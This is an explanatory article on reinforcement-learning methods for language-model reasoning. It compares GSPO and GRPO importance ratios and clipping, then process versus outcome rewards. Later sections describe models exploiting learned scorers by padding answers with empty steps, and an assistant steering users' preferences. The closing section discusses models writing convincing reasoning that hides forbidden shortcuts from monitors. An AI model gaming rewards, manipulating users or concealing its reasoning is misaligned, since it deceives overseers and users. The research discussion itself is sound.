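$s_i$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so it is 1.01 and 0.99 in the two examples above. GSPO multiplies the update from the whole answer by $s_i$ and drops the whole answer if $s_i$ passes a limit.

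Their main argument is that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. Since the reward is for the whole answer, the correction should also apply to the whole answer. They add that importance sampling works by averaging over many samples, while GRPO has only one sample from each next-token distribution. They therefore think the token ratios correct nothing and only add noise, which builds up over long answers.

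Leaving out clipping, the two methods have these gradients for a single answer:

$$\text{GRPO:}\quad \frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_t w_{i,t}\,g_{i,t}\qquad\qquad \text{GSPO:}\quad \frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_t s_i\,g_{i,t}.$$

GRPO weights each token by its own importance ratio, while GSPO uses one ratio for all the tokens in an answer. On fresh samples every ratio is 1, so the two gradients are identical.

Combining trajectory-level rewards with token-level updates does no harm by itself, because a trajectory-level reward already gives an unbiased update for every token when samples are fresh. Having only one sample per position isn't a decisive objection to token ratios either, since an importance ratio is still right on average and a training step averages over many thousands of positions. The token ratio is flawed because it leaves out the rest of the answer. GSPO's ratio includes the rest, but GSPO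 then takes a root based on the answer's length, so the ratio is no longer the exact correction. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has become 1% more likely, the exact weight is about 21,000 and GSPO's is 1.01. The case for GSPO therefore depends on how well it works in practice.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues also describe GSPO-token, a variant for tasks with several turns. It keeps one ratio for the whole answer but lets each token have its own advantage, $A_{i,t}$. If all the advantages in an answer are equal, GSPO-token is the same as GSPO. A developer can use it to correct for stale samples at the trajectory level and still assign credit token by token.

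### One token with a ratio of 3

In its experiments, the Qwen team set limits of 0.8 and 1.27 on GRPO's token ratios, and 0.9997 and 1.0004 on GSPO's answer ratios. GSPO's limits are much tighter because a ratio averaged over a long answer varies much less than the ratio for a single token.

Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, one token has a ratio of 3, and the rest have a ratio of 1. GSPO's ratio is then $3^{1/1000}$, or about 1.0011. The table shows the weight each method gives to the tokens' gradients.

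| Token | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, the token with ratio 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right answer, each other token | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, the token with ratio 3 | 3 | 1.0011 |
| Wrong answer, each other token | 1 | 1.0011 |

If the answer is right, GRPO clips only the one token whose probability has changed, while GSPO drops all 1,000. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises this for wasting good tokens, and points out that GSPO can also miss large changes that average out. If half the tokens became three times as likely and the other half a third as likely, GSPO's ratio would be exactly 1, and GSPO would use the whole answer without clipping.

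How much one token matters also depends on the answer's length. In a right answer of 1,000 tokens, a single token's ratio can rise to about 1.5 before GSPO drops the answer, while in one of 10,000 tokens it can rise to about 55. *ReSPO* (2026) objects to the root for a similar reason, because the root weakens the correction by an amount that depends on length.

### The first Qwen experiments

Zheng, Liu and colleagues tested GSPO on a Qwen mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The team took four training steps on each batch.

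GSPO's training reward rose steadily. With the same computation, it reached a higher training reward than GRPO and did better on the 2024 AIME and two programming tests, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces. The team had also seen GRPO runs collapse, and often could not recover them even by returning to an earlier version of the model and changing the clipping limits or the training problems.

GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, and adjusting the clipping limits did not eliminate the difference. GSPO still learned more despite using fewer tokens, and Zheng, Liu and colleagues see this as further evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy.

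Another possible explanation for the clipping is that GSPO's limits are very tight. Suppose random noise changes each token's ratio by about 1%, independently of the others. A single token's ratio would then almost never reach GRPO's limits. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, the noise shrinks to about 0.03%, but GSPO's lower limit is only about that far below 1. GSPO would therefore drop about one in six wrong answers and one in ten right ones because of noise alone. If so, the high clipped fraction is weak evidence about the quality of GRPO's gradients.

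The router makes training harder to stabilize. In this 48-layer model, about 10% of the experts active for a given answer change after every update. A token can then pass through partly different parameters, so its ratio fluctuates sharply. GRPO did not converge properly on this model without Routing Replay, which records the experts the old model used for each token and makes the current model reuse them when computing the ratios. Replay takes extra memory and communication, and it prevents the model from using the experts its router would now select.

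GSPO's lead in the comparison is more impressive because the GRPO runs had Routing Replay and the GSPO runs did not. Zheng, Liu and colleagues explain that the model still predicts text well whichever experts it uses, so the probability of a whole answer changes less erratically than the probabilities of its tokens. But GSPO differs from GRPO in the weight on each token, in what clipping removes and in how tight the clipping limits are, so the comparison shows that the combination works but can't show which difference is responsible.

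### The token-level objective as an approximation

Five months later, the Qwen team gave a different account in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which treats token-level objectives like GRPO's as legitimate approximations to the trajectory-level objective.

The derivation starts from the exact objective for stale samples, which is the average of the reward $R$ times the ratio for the whole answer. Write each token's ratio as $w_t=1+\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is small. Multiplying out the product gives

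$$\prod_t w_t=\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t,$$

which leaves out every term that multiplies two or more of the $\delta_t$ together. Since $\delta_t$ and $w_t$ differ only by a constant, they have the same gradient, and therefore

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[R\prod_t w_t\Big]\approx\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_t w_t\Big].$$

The left-hand side is the true gradient of the average reward, and the right-hand side is the gradient of an objective with a separate ratio for each token and one reward for the whole answer. On this account, combining per-token ratios with a single reward is sound as long as the ratios stay close to 1.

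For a two-token answer with ratios of 1.1 and 1.2, the exact product is 1.32 and the approximation is 1.30. The approximation leaves out 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an exact formula that accounts for the missing part by multiplying each $\delta_t$ by the ratios of all the later tokens. In this example, the formula gives the correct change of 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.2 = 0.32.

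In long answers, even tiny changes add up. The table assumes 1,000 tokens whose ratios all change by the same amount.

| Change in each token's ratio | Exact ratio for the answer | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| +0.01% | 1.105 | 1.1 |
| +0.1% | 2.72 | 2 |
| +1% | 21,000 | 11 |

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to $T$ tokens, the true improvement in average reward falls short of the approximate one by at most $2T(T-1)D^2$. Here $D$ is the largest share of probability that has moved between tokens at any position. With 1,000 tokens and a $D$ of 0.001, this limit is about 2, more than the whole range of the reward, and GRPO's clipping allows a much larger $D$. The bound is therefore a reason to keep the current model close to the one that wrote the answers, but it doesn't explain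 why training works at the distances developers use.

### Two engines and their experts

Two gaps can spoil the approximation. If $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the old model in the inference engine and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the same model in the training engine, a token's ratio splits into

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

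The first factor measures the mismatch between the engines, and the second measures staleness. Zheng, Lin and colleagues conclude that both factors must be close to 1.

Routers widen both gaps. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a paper on a training system, explains that a router scores the experts and keeps the top few. If two experts score 0.301 and 0.300, a rounding difference between the engines can reverse their order and send the token through a different network. This can happen at every layer for every token.

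Developers can replay the expert choices of either engine. Vanilla Routing Replay (R2) reuses the experts that the old model picks in the training engine, which reduces the effect of staleness. Rollout Routing Replay (R3) reuses the experts that the inference engine used while writing the answer, which reduces both the effect of staleness and the mismatch between the engines. Both methods train the model with replayed experts instead of the ones it would pick itself, so the model being trained differs slightly from the one developers will use. R2 avoids this on the first mini-batch, when the old and current models are still the same, but R3 does not.

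### Which runs collapsed

The Qwen team tested the theory on the same 30-billion-parameter base model, again after some fine-tuning, using hundreds of thousands of hours of processor time. They deliberately made the mismatch between the inference and training engines large by using 8-bit numbers for inference and 16-bit numbers for training. They trained the model on 4,096 mathematics problems and tested it on 90 competition problems, generating 32 answers to each.

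The basic method, MiniRL, uses the token-level objective, subtracts the group mean from the reward and clips token by token. It does not divide by the answer's length or the group's standard deviation. Its correction covers both gaps, but its clipping rule depends only on staleness.

| Training steps per batch | Stable | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MiniRL; MiniRL with division by length | MiniRL without the correction for engine mismatch |
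| 2 | MiniRL with R2 or R3 | MiniRL without replay; MiniRL with R2 but no clipping |
| 4 or 8 | MiniRL with R3 | MiniRL with R2 |

With one step per batch, plain MiniRL had the best scores and the most stable training. Dividing by length lowered the scores, as the theory predicts for an objective that no longer approximates the true one, but it did not cause a collapse. Removing the correction for engine mismatch made training collapse quickly. R3 reduced the mismatch but did not improve accuracy, and it made results worse when combined with division by length.

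With more steps per batch, stable training required both clipping and replay. R2 did better than R3 at two steps but worse at four and eight. Zheng, Lin and colleagues suggest that the harm from borrowed experts outweighs the benefit of R3 when samples are nearly fresh, but that the benefit becomes greater than the harm as samples get older.

All the stable recipes reached similar peak scores. In a separate test with a smaller model, three different sets of fine-tuning data also led to similar results after long training. Stability therefore seems to matter mainly because it lets developers keep training until the model stops improving.

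This account is hard to reconcile with the team's earlier one. In July, the team blamed token ratios for the collapses and presented trajectory-level correction as the solution. In December, it described token ratios as an inherent part of a sound objective, and it trained the same base model stably with token-level correction and token-level clipping. The December experiments did not include GSPO, and the team left clipping by whole answers to future work.

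Other teams have found that replay's effects vary. *Relax* (2026) reports that R3 cut the mismatch in probabilities by about 38% on a model of the same kind, but the reward followed the same course with and without it. In *Miles v0.1*, the developers expect R3 to have only limited effects in asynchronous training, where the mismatch has many other causes. *Stale but Stable* (2026), however, tested R3 in asynchronous training and found that it helped most when combined with GSPO, so GSPO does not always make replay redundant. *Router Drift Control* (2026) offers an alternative that leaves the current model's choice of experts alone and filters out answers whose routing has changed too much.

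### GSPO without its importance weights

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more directly what makes GSPO work by removing part of it. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, they kept GSPO's clipping of whole answers but set the weight $s_i$ to 1. They trained a Qwen mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems, updating the model that wrote the answers every eight steps. The learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped.

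Yao and colleagues call this result preliminary, but the formula gives reason to expect it. Their clipping limits were 0.9994 and 1.0008, so a right answer that is not clipped has a weight of at most 1.0008, and a wrong one has a weight of at least 0.9994. Unless the weights of right answers often fall far below 1, or those of wrong answers often rise far above it, nearly all the weights are within a fraction of a percent of 1. The importance weights therefore correct almost nothing, and GSPO in practice is plain policy gradient training with a rule for discarding answers.

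GRPO's correction is also mostly unnecessary. When Yao and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics, GRPO and versions without its importance weights performed almost identically, but training collapsed when they removed both the weights and clipping. Widening the clipping limits from 0.8 and 1.2 to 0.4 and 3.0 sped up learning without making it unstable. The exception was a stress test in which the model learned only from answers written before training began.

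Zhang, Kim and colleagues found the same with a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Removing the correction did not destabilise GRPO, Dr. GRPO, DAPO or GSPO. Removing clipping made GRPO unstable, but not Dr. GRPO, whose final reward after 300 steps was 0.74 normally, 0.71 without the correction and 0.73 without clipping. The researchers think Dr. GRPO needs clipping less because it doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation and so makes smaller updates.

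These results are compatible with the Qwen team's finding that training collapses without the correction, because the two concern different ratios. Zhang, Kim and colleagues recomputed the old model's probabilities in the training engine, so their ratio measured only staleness. The Qwen team removed the correction for engine mismatch in a test designed to make that mismatch large.

The same distinction may explain why results for training with one step per batch disagree. This setting was the most stable in the Qwen experiments, but on Countdown, GRPO with one step per batch improved at first and then collapsed. Its ratio was always exactly 1, so it never clipped anything, and Zhang, Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to this. A ratio fixed at 1 also does not correct for the difference between the engines.

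### Ratios for segments

If a token is too small a unit and an answer too large, a segment might be a good compromise. *HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) tests this idea. Its method splits an answer where the model was most uncertain about the next token, and uses the geometric mean of the token ratios within each segment. Suppose the 1,000-token answer from the earlier example has 20 segments of 50 tokens. The segment with the unusual token has a ratio of about 1.022, so a limit just below that would remove that segment's 50 tokens and keep the other 950.

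They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. On the 2025 AIME, HISPO scored 8.3%, compared with 5.8% for GSPO and 4.6% for GRPO. The test has 30 problems, each answered eight times, so HISPO's lead over GSPO is six correct answers out of 240. HISPO matched or beat every other method on five of six tests. On this small model, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, GSPO barely beat GRPO, averaging 27.1% against 26.8%.

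HISPO also gives uncertain segments a larger share of the answer's advantage, so it changes credit as well as correction. Its answers also grew longer than those of the other methods. Lai-Dang and Shin acknowledge that their results do not prove the segments caused the improvement.

*Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (Glazyrina, Kryzhanovskiy and Ischenko, 2026) combines the levels differently, keeping a geometric mean over the whole answer but gradually reducing the weight of any token whose ratio is far from 1. An unusual token then loses most of its influence, while the rest of the answer still counts. The paper reports more stable training and higher accuracy than earlier methods on mathematics and programming.

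### Which updates clipping needs to block

Qi and colleagues looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent a collapse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should eventually reach 100% accuracy on them. Training with token ratios but no clipping collapsed. It became stable when they blocked only the updates that came from wrong answers and applied to tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 since the model wrote them. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates. The collapse probably happened because training penalized tokens to which the model had reasonably assigned a high probability, which damages what the model has already learned.

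The restriction worked only when the probabilities came from the inference engine. It failed when Qi and colleagues measured the fall from the training engine's recomputed probabilities. MiniRL measures staleness that way, and it also collapsed in their tests, although it had been stable with replay in the Qwen team's tests.

Ordinary ratio clipping is poor at singling out such updates. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81. This is just above the usual lower limit of 0.8, so the update isn't clipped, even though almost a fifth of the probability has moved to other tokens. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and GRPO clips it, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. Qi and colleagues' method, DPPO, therefore limits the change in probability instead of the ratio, but still applies the limit to each token separately.

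Zhang, Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with LGPO, which filters whole answers without using a ratio. It skips an answer if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is above about 0.86, meaning that the model is already confident of it. On four mathematics tests, LGPO averaged 26.0% against GRPO's 25.5% with one small model, and 34.0% against 33.0% with another. With one step per batch, LGPO remained stable but GRPO collapsed. Training also collapsed within 100 steps when they dropped the same share of answers at random, and when they dropped only the confident answers with positive advantages. As in Qi and colleagues' experiments, the updates that made training unstable included those that punish high-probability text.

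These findings suggest that GSPO may be stable because its tight limits discard many answers, including wrong ones that have already become less likely, which are where the harmful updates occur. This explanation does not depend on matching the unit of reward. Dropping a whole answer is a blunt way to block those updates, and it gets less reliable as answers get longer. If a token in a wrong answer falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and nothing else changes, GSPO drops the answer if it has 1,000 tokens but keeps it if it has 10,000.

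Methods other than trajectory-level clipping can also stabilise a mixture-of-experts model. Qi and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter Qwen base model with DPPO and no routing replay. Training stayed stable, and DPPO did better than GRPO and another token-level method, CISPO, even when those two used R3. Stability therefore comes mostly from limiting how far each update can take the model from the one that generated the answers, and from keeping the two engines consistent. GSPO is a simple way to impose such a limit without replay. It is still unclear whether clipping whole answers has any further advantage, because none of these experiments compares it with equally strict token-level clipping.

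## Why not reward each reasoning step?

Correcting for stale samples can stabilise training, but it doesn't separate useful steps from useless ones. The direct way to do that is to score each step and use the scores as rewards. In theory, this reduces the number of trajectories a model needs to learn from. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI were testing the idea before GRPO existed, but DeepSeek trained its R1 models to reason without step scores.

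### Right answers and right reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. They measured the final-answer error rate, which is the share of problems with a wrong result, and the trace error rate, which is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found a mistake in the working. Finding a wrong step requires a person to read the solution, whereas a program can check the final result.

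Uesato and colleagues used a simple kind of reinforcement learning called expert iteration, in which the model samples many solutions and learns to imitate the best ones. For pure outcome feedback, the best solutions were those with the right final answer. The first process-based method used no scores, because the model imitated solutions written by people. They also trained two reward models. One learned from final answers to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end correctly, and the other learned from human labels to predict whether the steps so far were correct.

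At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. Errors are in per cent.

| What the model imitated | How it chose a solution | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with right answers | majority vote | 19.8 | 23.5 |
| Human solutions | majority vote | 11.4 | 22.3 |
| Its own solutions with right answers | outcome reward model | 12.4 | 16.6 |
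| Human solutions | outcome reward model | 4.4 | 14.8 |
| Human solutions | process reward model | 3.5 | 14.1 |
| Its own solutions that the outcome reward model preferred | outcome reward model | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| Human solutions, then its own that the outcome reward model preferred | outcome reward model | 3.4 | 12.7 |
| Human solutions, then its own steps that the process reward model preferred | process reward model | 3.8 | 12.9 |

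Training on final answers alone produced almost as many right answers as imitating people, and it needed only the correct number for each problem instead of a full written solution. But more of its right answers had faulty working. The size of that difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. The 11.4% in the second row would be 4.8% or 18.0% by the same standards.

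The last two rows come closest to testing step rewards in training, and their results are practically tied. When the models wrote only one solution, always taking the most likely next token, the model trained with the outcome reward model got 31.2% of answers wrong, and the other got 34.4% wrong.

The tie is less surprising given what the outcome reward model learned. Although it was trained on final-answer labels, its predictions matched those labels only 77% of the time, and matched the human step labels 85% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for such a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may depend on the subject, since in mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

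### Ranking solutions is easier than training on the ranks

OpenAI collected far more step labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and used the labels to train a process reward model based on GPT-4. A fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition-style problems. Each solution's score was the product of the reward model's scores for its steps, and the highest-scoring solution was right for 78.2% of the problems.

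Given 100 solutions to each of 234 newer exam questions in mathematics and science, the process reward model picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with the same solutions for both, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Process labels again gave better results at every dataset size. They argue that most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking a whole solution wrong adds little information, while step labels show where the error is.

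These experiments tested how well reward models select among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues chose not to use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so the scores didn't change it. The reward model only had to rank a right solution above the wrong ones in the sample. In reinforcement learning, the model learns to produce whatever scores well, including wrong solutions that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

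One of the published mistakes shows why an error by the reward model matters more in training than in ranking. Two people have identical bags of five balls, each a different colour. One moves a random ball to the other's bag, and the other then moves a random ball back. A solution counted five ways for the bags to end up the same, when there are ten, and the reward model accepted it. In ranking, this mistake gets one problem wrong, but in training it would reinforce the faulty way of counting each time the language model used it.

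Ranking can also reveal a weak scorer if there are enough candidates. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model's choices got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because larger sets contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly. The process reward model's choices didn't get worse. That is encouraging, but choosing among 1,860 samples from a fixed model tests a scorer less severely than updating a model thousands of times towards higher scores.

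### Step scores inside GRPO

The DeepSeek researchers who introduced GRPO did use step scores for reinforcement learning. In their process version, a token in step $m$ of answer $i$ has the advantage

$$A_{i,m}=\sum_{k\ge m}\tilde r_{i,k},$$

where $\tilde r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$, normalised across the group. If an answer has normalised scores of +1, +0.5 and −2, the tokens of its three steps get −0.5, −1.5 and −2, so the late mistake counts against the two good steps as well.

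They compared this with outcome rewards on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and process rewards did better on two mathematics tests. Both methods used learned reward models, however, so the result is evidence only that step scores beat a learned score for the whole answer. A program that checks the answer would be a stronger baseline.

### Why DeepSeek gave them up

A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* listed process reward models among the team's unsuccessful attempts. The first difficulty was defining a step, because a long text full of unfinished ideas and second thoughts can be divided almost anywhere. Steps are clearer in a solution to a school problem, which has one per line, and in an agent's work, where tool calls provide natural boundaries.

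Judging a step is also difficult. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale and is not fully reliable. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, puts the share of wrong labels in OpenAI's carefully made dataset at about 20%. Exploratory reasoning, with its detours, is especially hard to judge. In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues report step scores that favoured the weaker of two models with 1.5 billion parameters. On the 2024 AIME, a Qwen base model had an average step score of 0.37 and solved 7.2% of the problems, while a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.24 but solved 28.7%.

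DeepSeek's last objection was that models inevitably learn to exploit a learned scorer. Developers can retrain the scorer, but this takes more computation and complicates the training system. The clearest evidence in *DeepSeek-R1* comes from a different reward model, which scored the helpfulness of answers to general questions. As training with this model continued, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The team therefore used such preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. Because this reward model did not grade individual reasoning steps, the example is evidence against learned rewards in general, not against step-by-step credit in particular.

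DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for ranking answers and guiding search. In large-scale reinforcement learning, the team judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation, but added that its failure does not prove the approach unworkable. Step scores were also less urgent because R1-Zero's accuracy had risen with a simple answer checker.

### How safe, empty steps can win

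Lightman and colleagues found one form of exploitation before any training took place. In an early phase of labelling, labellers judged several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they had marked positive, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress". None of these steps was wrong, so a scorer that checks only for errors would pass them all.

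Summing step scores lets a model earn reward by restating the problem. Suppose a scorer gives 0.95 to any sentence that restates the pencil problem, since there is little in it to get wrong, and 0.80 to a correct calculation, where its confidence is lower. The model writes three answers. The direct one has two calculations. The padded one has four restatements followed by the same two calculations. The empty one has six restatements and no answer to the problem.

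| Answer | Sum of scores | GRPO advantage of the first token | Lowest score | Lowest score plus outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.6 | −3.16 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Padded | 5.4 | −0.63 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Empty | 5.7 | +3.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

GRPO's normalisation does not help. The average step in this group scores 0.91, so every restatement is above average and every calculation is below it. Training therefore makes the empty answer more likely and penalises the direct solution most. Adding an outcome reward of 1 to the plain sums gives 2.6, 6.4 and 5.7. A correct answer then scores highest, but the direct solution still comes last, and a few more restatements would make the empty answer score highest again.

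If restatements instead scored below the group's average, each one would lower the total, and the model would learn to write fewer steps. In both cases, summing the scores makes the reward depend on the number of steps, regardless of whether they are correct.

A method called PURE uses the lowest of the coming step scores instead of their sum. This suits mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a solution. Padding no longer raises the score, so the direct and padded answers tie. The empty answer still leads by 0.15, because the scorer gives safe steps higher scores and this answer contains no risky ones, but making it longer cannot increase its lead. An outcome reward of 1 is then enough to put both right answers ahead.

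Using the lowest step score as the reward makes the reward less precise. A correct first step followed by a mistake gets the mistake's low score, much as it would under an outcome reward. Li and colleagues add that the lowest score in a long answer may belong to a harmless detour, and every other step then gets that score too. When ranking finished solutions, it makes little difference whether the step scores are combined by taking the minimum or the product. Lightman and colleagues got 77.6% with the minimum and 78.2% with the product, and they note that the product slightly favours solutions with fewer steps.

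### Measuring progress without a trained scorer

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, avoid the separate scorer by using the model's own confidence. They cut an answer into segments at points where the model was unsure of the next token. At each boundary they append the known correct answer and read off the probability that the model gives it. The change in this probability over segment $k$ is $\Delta C_k$, and the segment's advantage is

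$$A_{i,k}=r_i-\text{mean}(r)+\alpha\,\Delta C_k,$$

with $\alpha=1.2$. The first part is GRPO's comparison of outcomes, without the division by the standard deviation.

In the original pencil group, where one answer in four was right, suppose writing 3 × 12 = 36 raises the model's probability for 31 from 0.2 to 0.7. The multiplication then gets 0.75 + 0.6 = 1.35 in the right answer. It also gets −0.25 + 0.6 = +0.35 in the answer that went wrong afterwards, where GRPO would have penalised it. The remark that pencils are always useful barely changes the probability, so it keeps roughly the 0.75 it gets for being in a right answer. Repeating the remark earns no extra progress reward, because that reward depends only on how much each segment changes the probability, and an empty segment doesn't change it. A step that prepares for later work may still get too little credit, as in SHAPE.

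Wang and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems. As a control, they ran GRPO with Skywork, a trained process reward model. Each cell gives the average accuracy on four tests, in per cent, and the average length.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with Skywork | GRPO-VPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.0, 3,772 tokens | 40.7, 3,607 tokens | 43.6, 3,355 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.2, 3,620 tokens | 52.0, 3,791 tokens | 52.3, 3,121 tokens |
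| Gemma-2-2B | 11.1, 3,115 tokens | not tested | 11.7, 2,399 tokens |

The trained scorer made almost no difference on the small Qwen model and added 0.8 points on the larger one. GRPO-VPS did slightly better than both alternatives. Most of its 2.6-point gain on the small model came from one test, AMC23, while the score on the 2024 AIME fell from 18.3% to 15.0%. On MATH, the largest test, the small model improved from 68.8% to 72.2% and the larger one only from 75.4% to 75.6%. The reported lengths may be unreliable, because the paper gives a limit of 3,072 tokens for testing and all the Qwen average lengths are above it.

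The method also helped outside mathematics. Wang and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-1.7B on questions from many subjects, and the model scored 54.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 52.7% when trained with GRPO.

Rewarding progress at each step is useful as a correction to the outcome reward but cannot replace it. When the small model was rewarded for progress alone, its accuracy on MATH was 50.1%, far below the 68.8% it reached when rewarded for outcomes alone.

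It is less certain whether the signal identifies good steps. Wang and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's human labels, leaving out neutral steps. When the small Qwen model's confidence marked a step as good, the labellers agreed 74% of the time. But about 73% of all steps in that dataset are correct, so calling every step good might have done nearly as well, depending on the share of good steps in their sample. The accuracy gains are better evidence for the method than this agreement.

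### Folding step scores into one reward

Step-GRPO keeps a trained scorer, but gives each answer a single reward. If an answer has $n$ steps with scores $p_1,\dots,p_n$, Li and colleagues compute

$$r=\frac{1}{\ln(n+e)}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_{ij}\,p_j,$$

where $e\approx2.718$. For each $i$, the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1, and they are larger for steps that come early or score highly. The double sum divided by $n$ is therefore a weighted average of the step scores, and the logarithm reduces the reward for answers with many steps. They combine this with rewards for format and for a right answer in the ratio 1:4:3, with 4 for the right answer. If those are the weights, no wrong answer can outscore a right one with the same format.

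The formula handles padding well. It gives the direct, padded and empty pencil answers 0.52, 0.44 and 0.44, so the direct solution scores highest even before the outcome reward is counted. Most of this effect comes from dividing by the logarithm.

The weighted average handles mistakes badly. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the paper's settings give the bad last step about 1% of the weight, and the weighted average is 0.89. The plain average would be 0.70 and the minimum 0.1. The weights emphasise steps that already look good, although Li and colleagues say they emphasise critical steps, so only the outcome reward can penalise a late error. The method also still assigns credit to the whole trajectory rather than to individual steps.

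They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on about 11,000 problems for an estimated $38. DeepScaleR started from the same model and trained with rule-based rewards on different data.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 28.7%, 11,815 tokens | 71.5%, 7,906 tokens | 84.6% |
| DeepScaleR | 31.4%, 7,310 tokens | 73.6%, 4,643 tokens | 87.6% |
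| Step-GRPO | 36.7%, 2,779 tokens | 76.5%, 3,146 tokens | 88.0% |

The gains on AMC and MATH500 over DeepScaleR are small, and 36.7% on the AIME is 11 problems out of 30. The reported reduction in length is large, but the two lengths may come from different test conditions. Li and colleagues report a testing limit of 8,000 tokens, and the starting model's average length on the AIME is well above that.

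A closer comparison used the same starting model but rewarded short, correct answers instead of using the step scores. Between training steps 1,000 and 2,500, accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60% with that reward and from about 50% to 80% with Step-GRPO. Li and colleagues also report that their weighted average of the step scores beat the minimum, mean and maximum. If only Step-GRPO's formula includes the division for length, that second comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights.

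### Does rewarding the reasoning make a model easier to oversee?

Besides accuracy, steps matter because an outcome reward reinforces whatever led to a right answer, including bad reasoning. One model that Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers correctly calculated how many face masks a man uses in two days, but its solution included the nonsensical sentence "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". The reward did nothing to discourage this. Such a solution would be little help to a pupil trying to learn the method.

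In other fields, bad methods can lead to better outcomes. Uesato and colleagues imagine that an assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its merits, the assistant gets no reward for changing what they will want later.

This protection holds when each action gets credit only for its own rating, as in Uesato and colleagues' training with a process reward model, which treated every step as a separate episode. But in GRPO's process version, an early step also gets credit for the scores of all later steps, so an action that inflates later ratings would be rewarded for doing so.

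Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Safer methods often perform worse, and this loss in performance is known as an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues describe the tax here as negative because their process reward model also chose better answers. Their evidence comes from using the model to choose among solutions to mathematics problems, so it does not establish that training on step scores would have the same benefit.

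The opposing argument is that rewarding written reasoning rewards whatever text scores well. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the written steps need not represent the network's internal computation of the answer. A model could therefore raise its score by reasoning better, or by reaching its answers as before and writing more convincing steps. If the scorer cannot distinguish the two, training reinforces both. This matters most when people read the reasoning to find out whether a model is cheating. Penalising a passage that mentions a forbidden shortcut discourages both using the shortcut and mentioning it, and the model may more easily learn to stop mentioning it.

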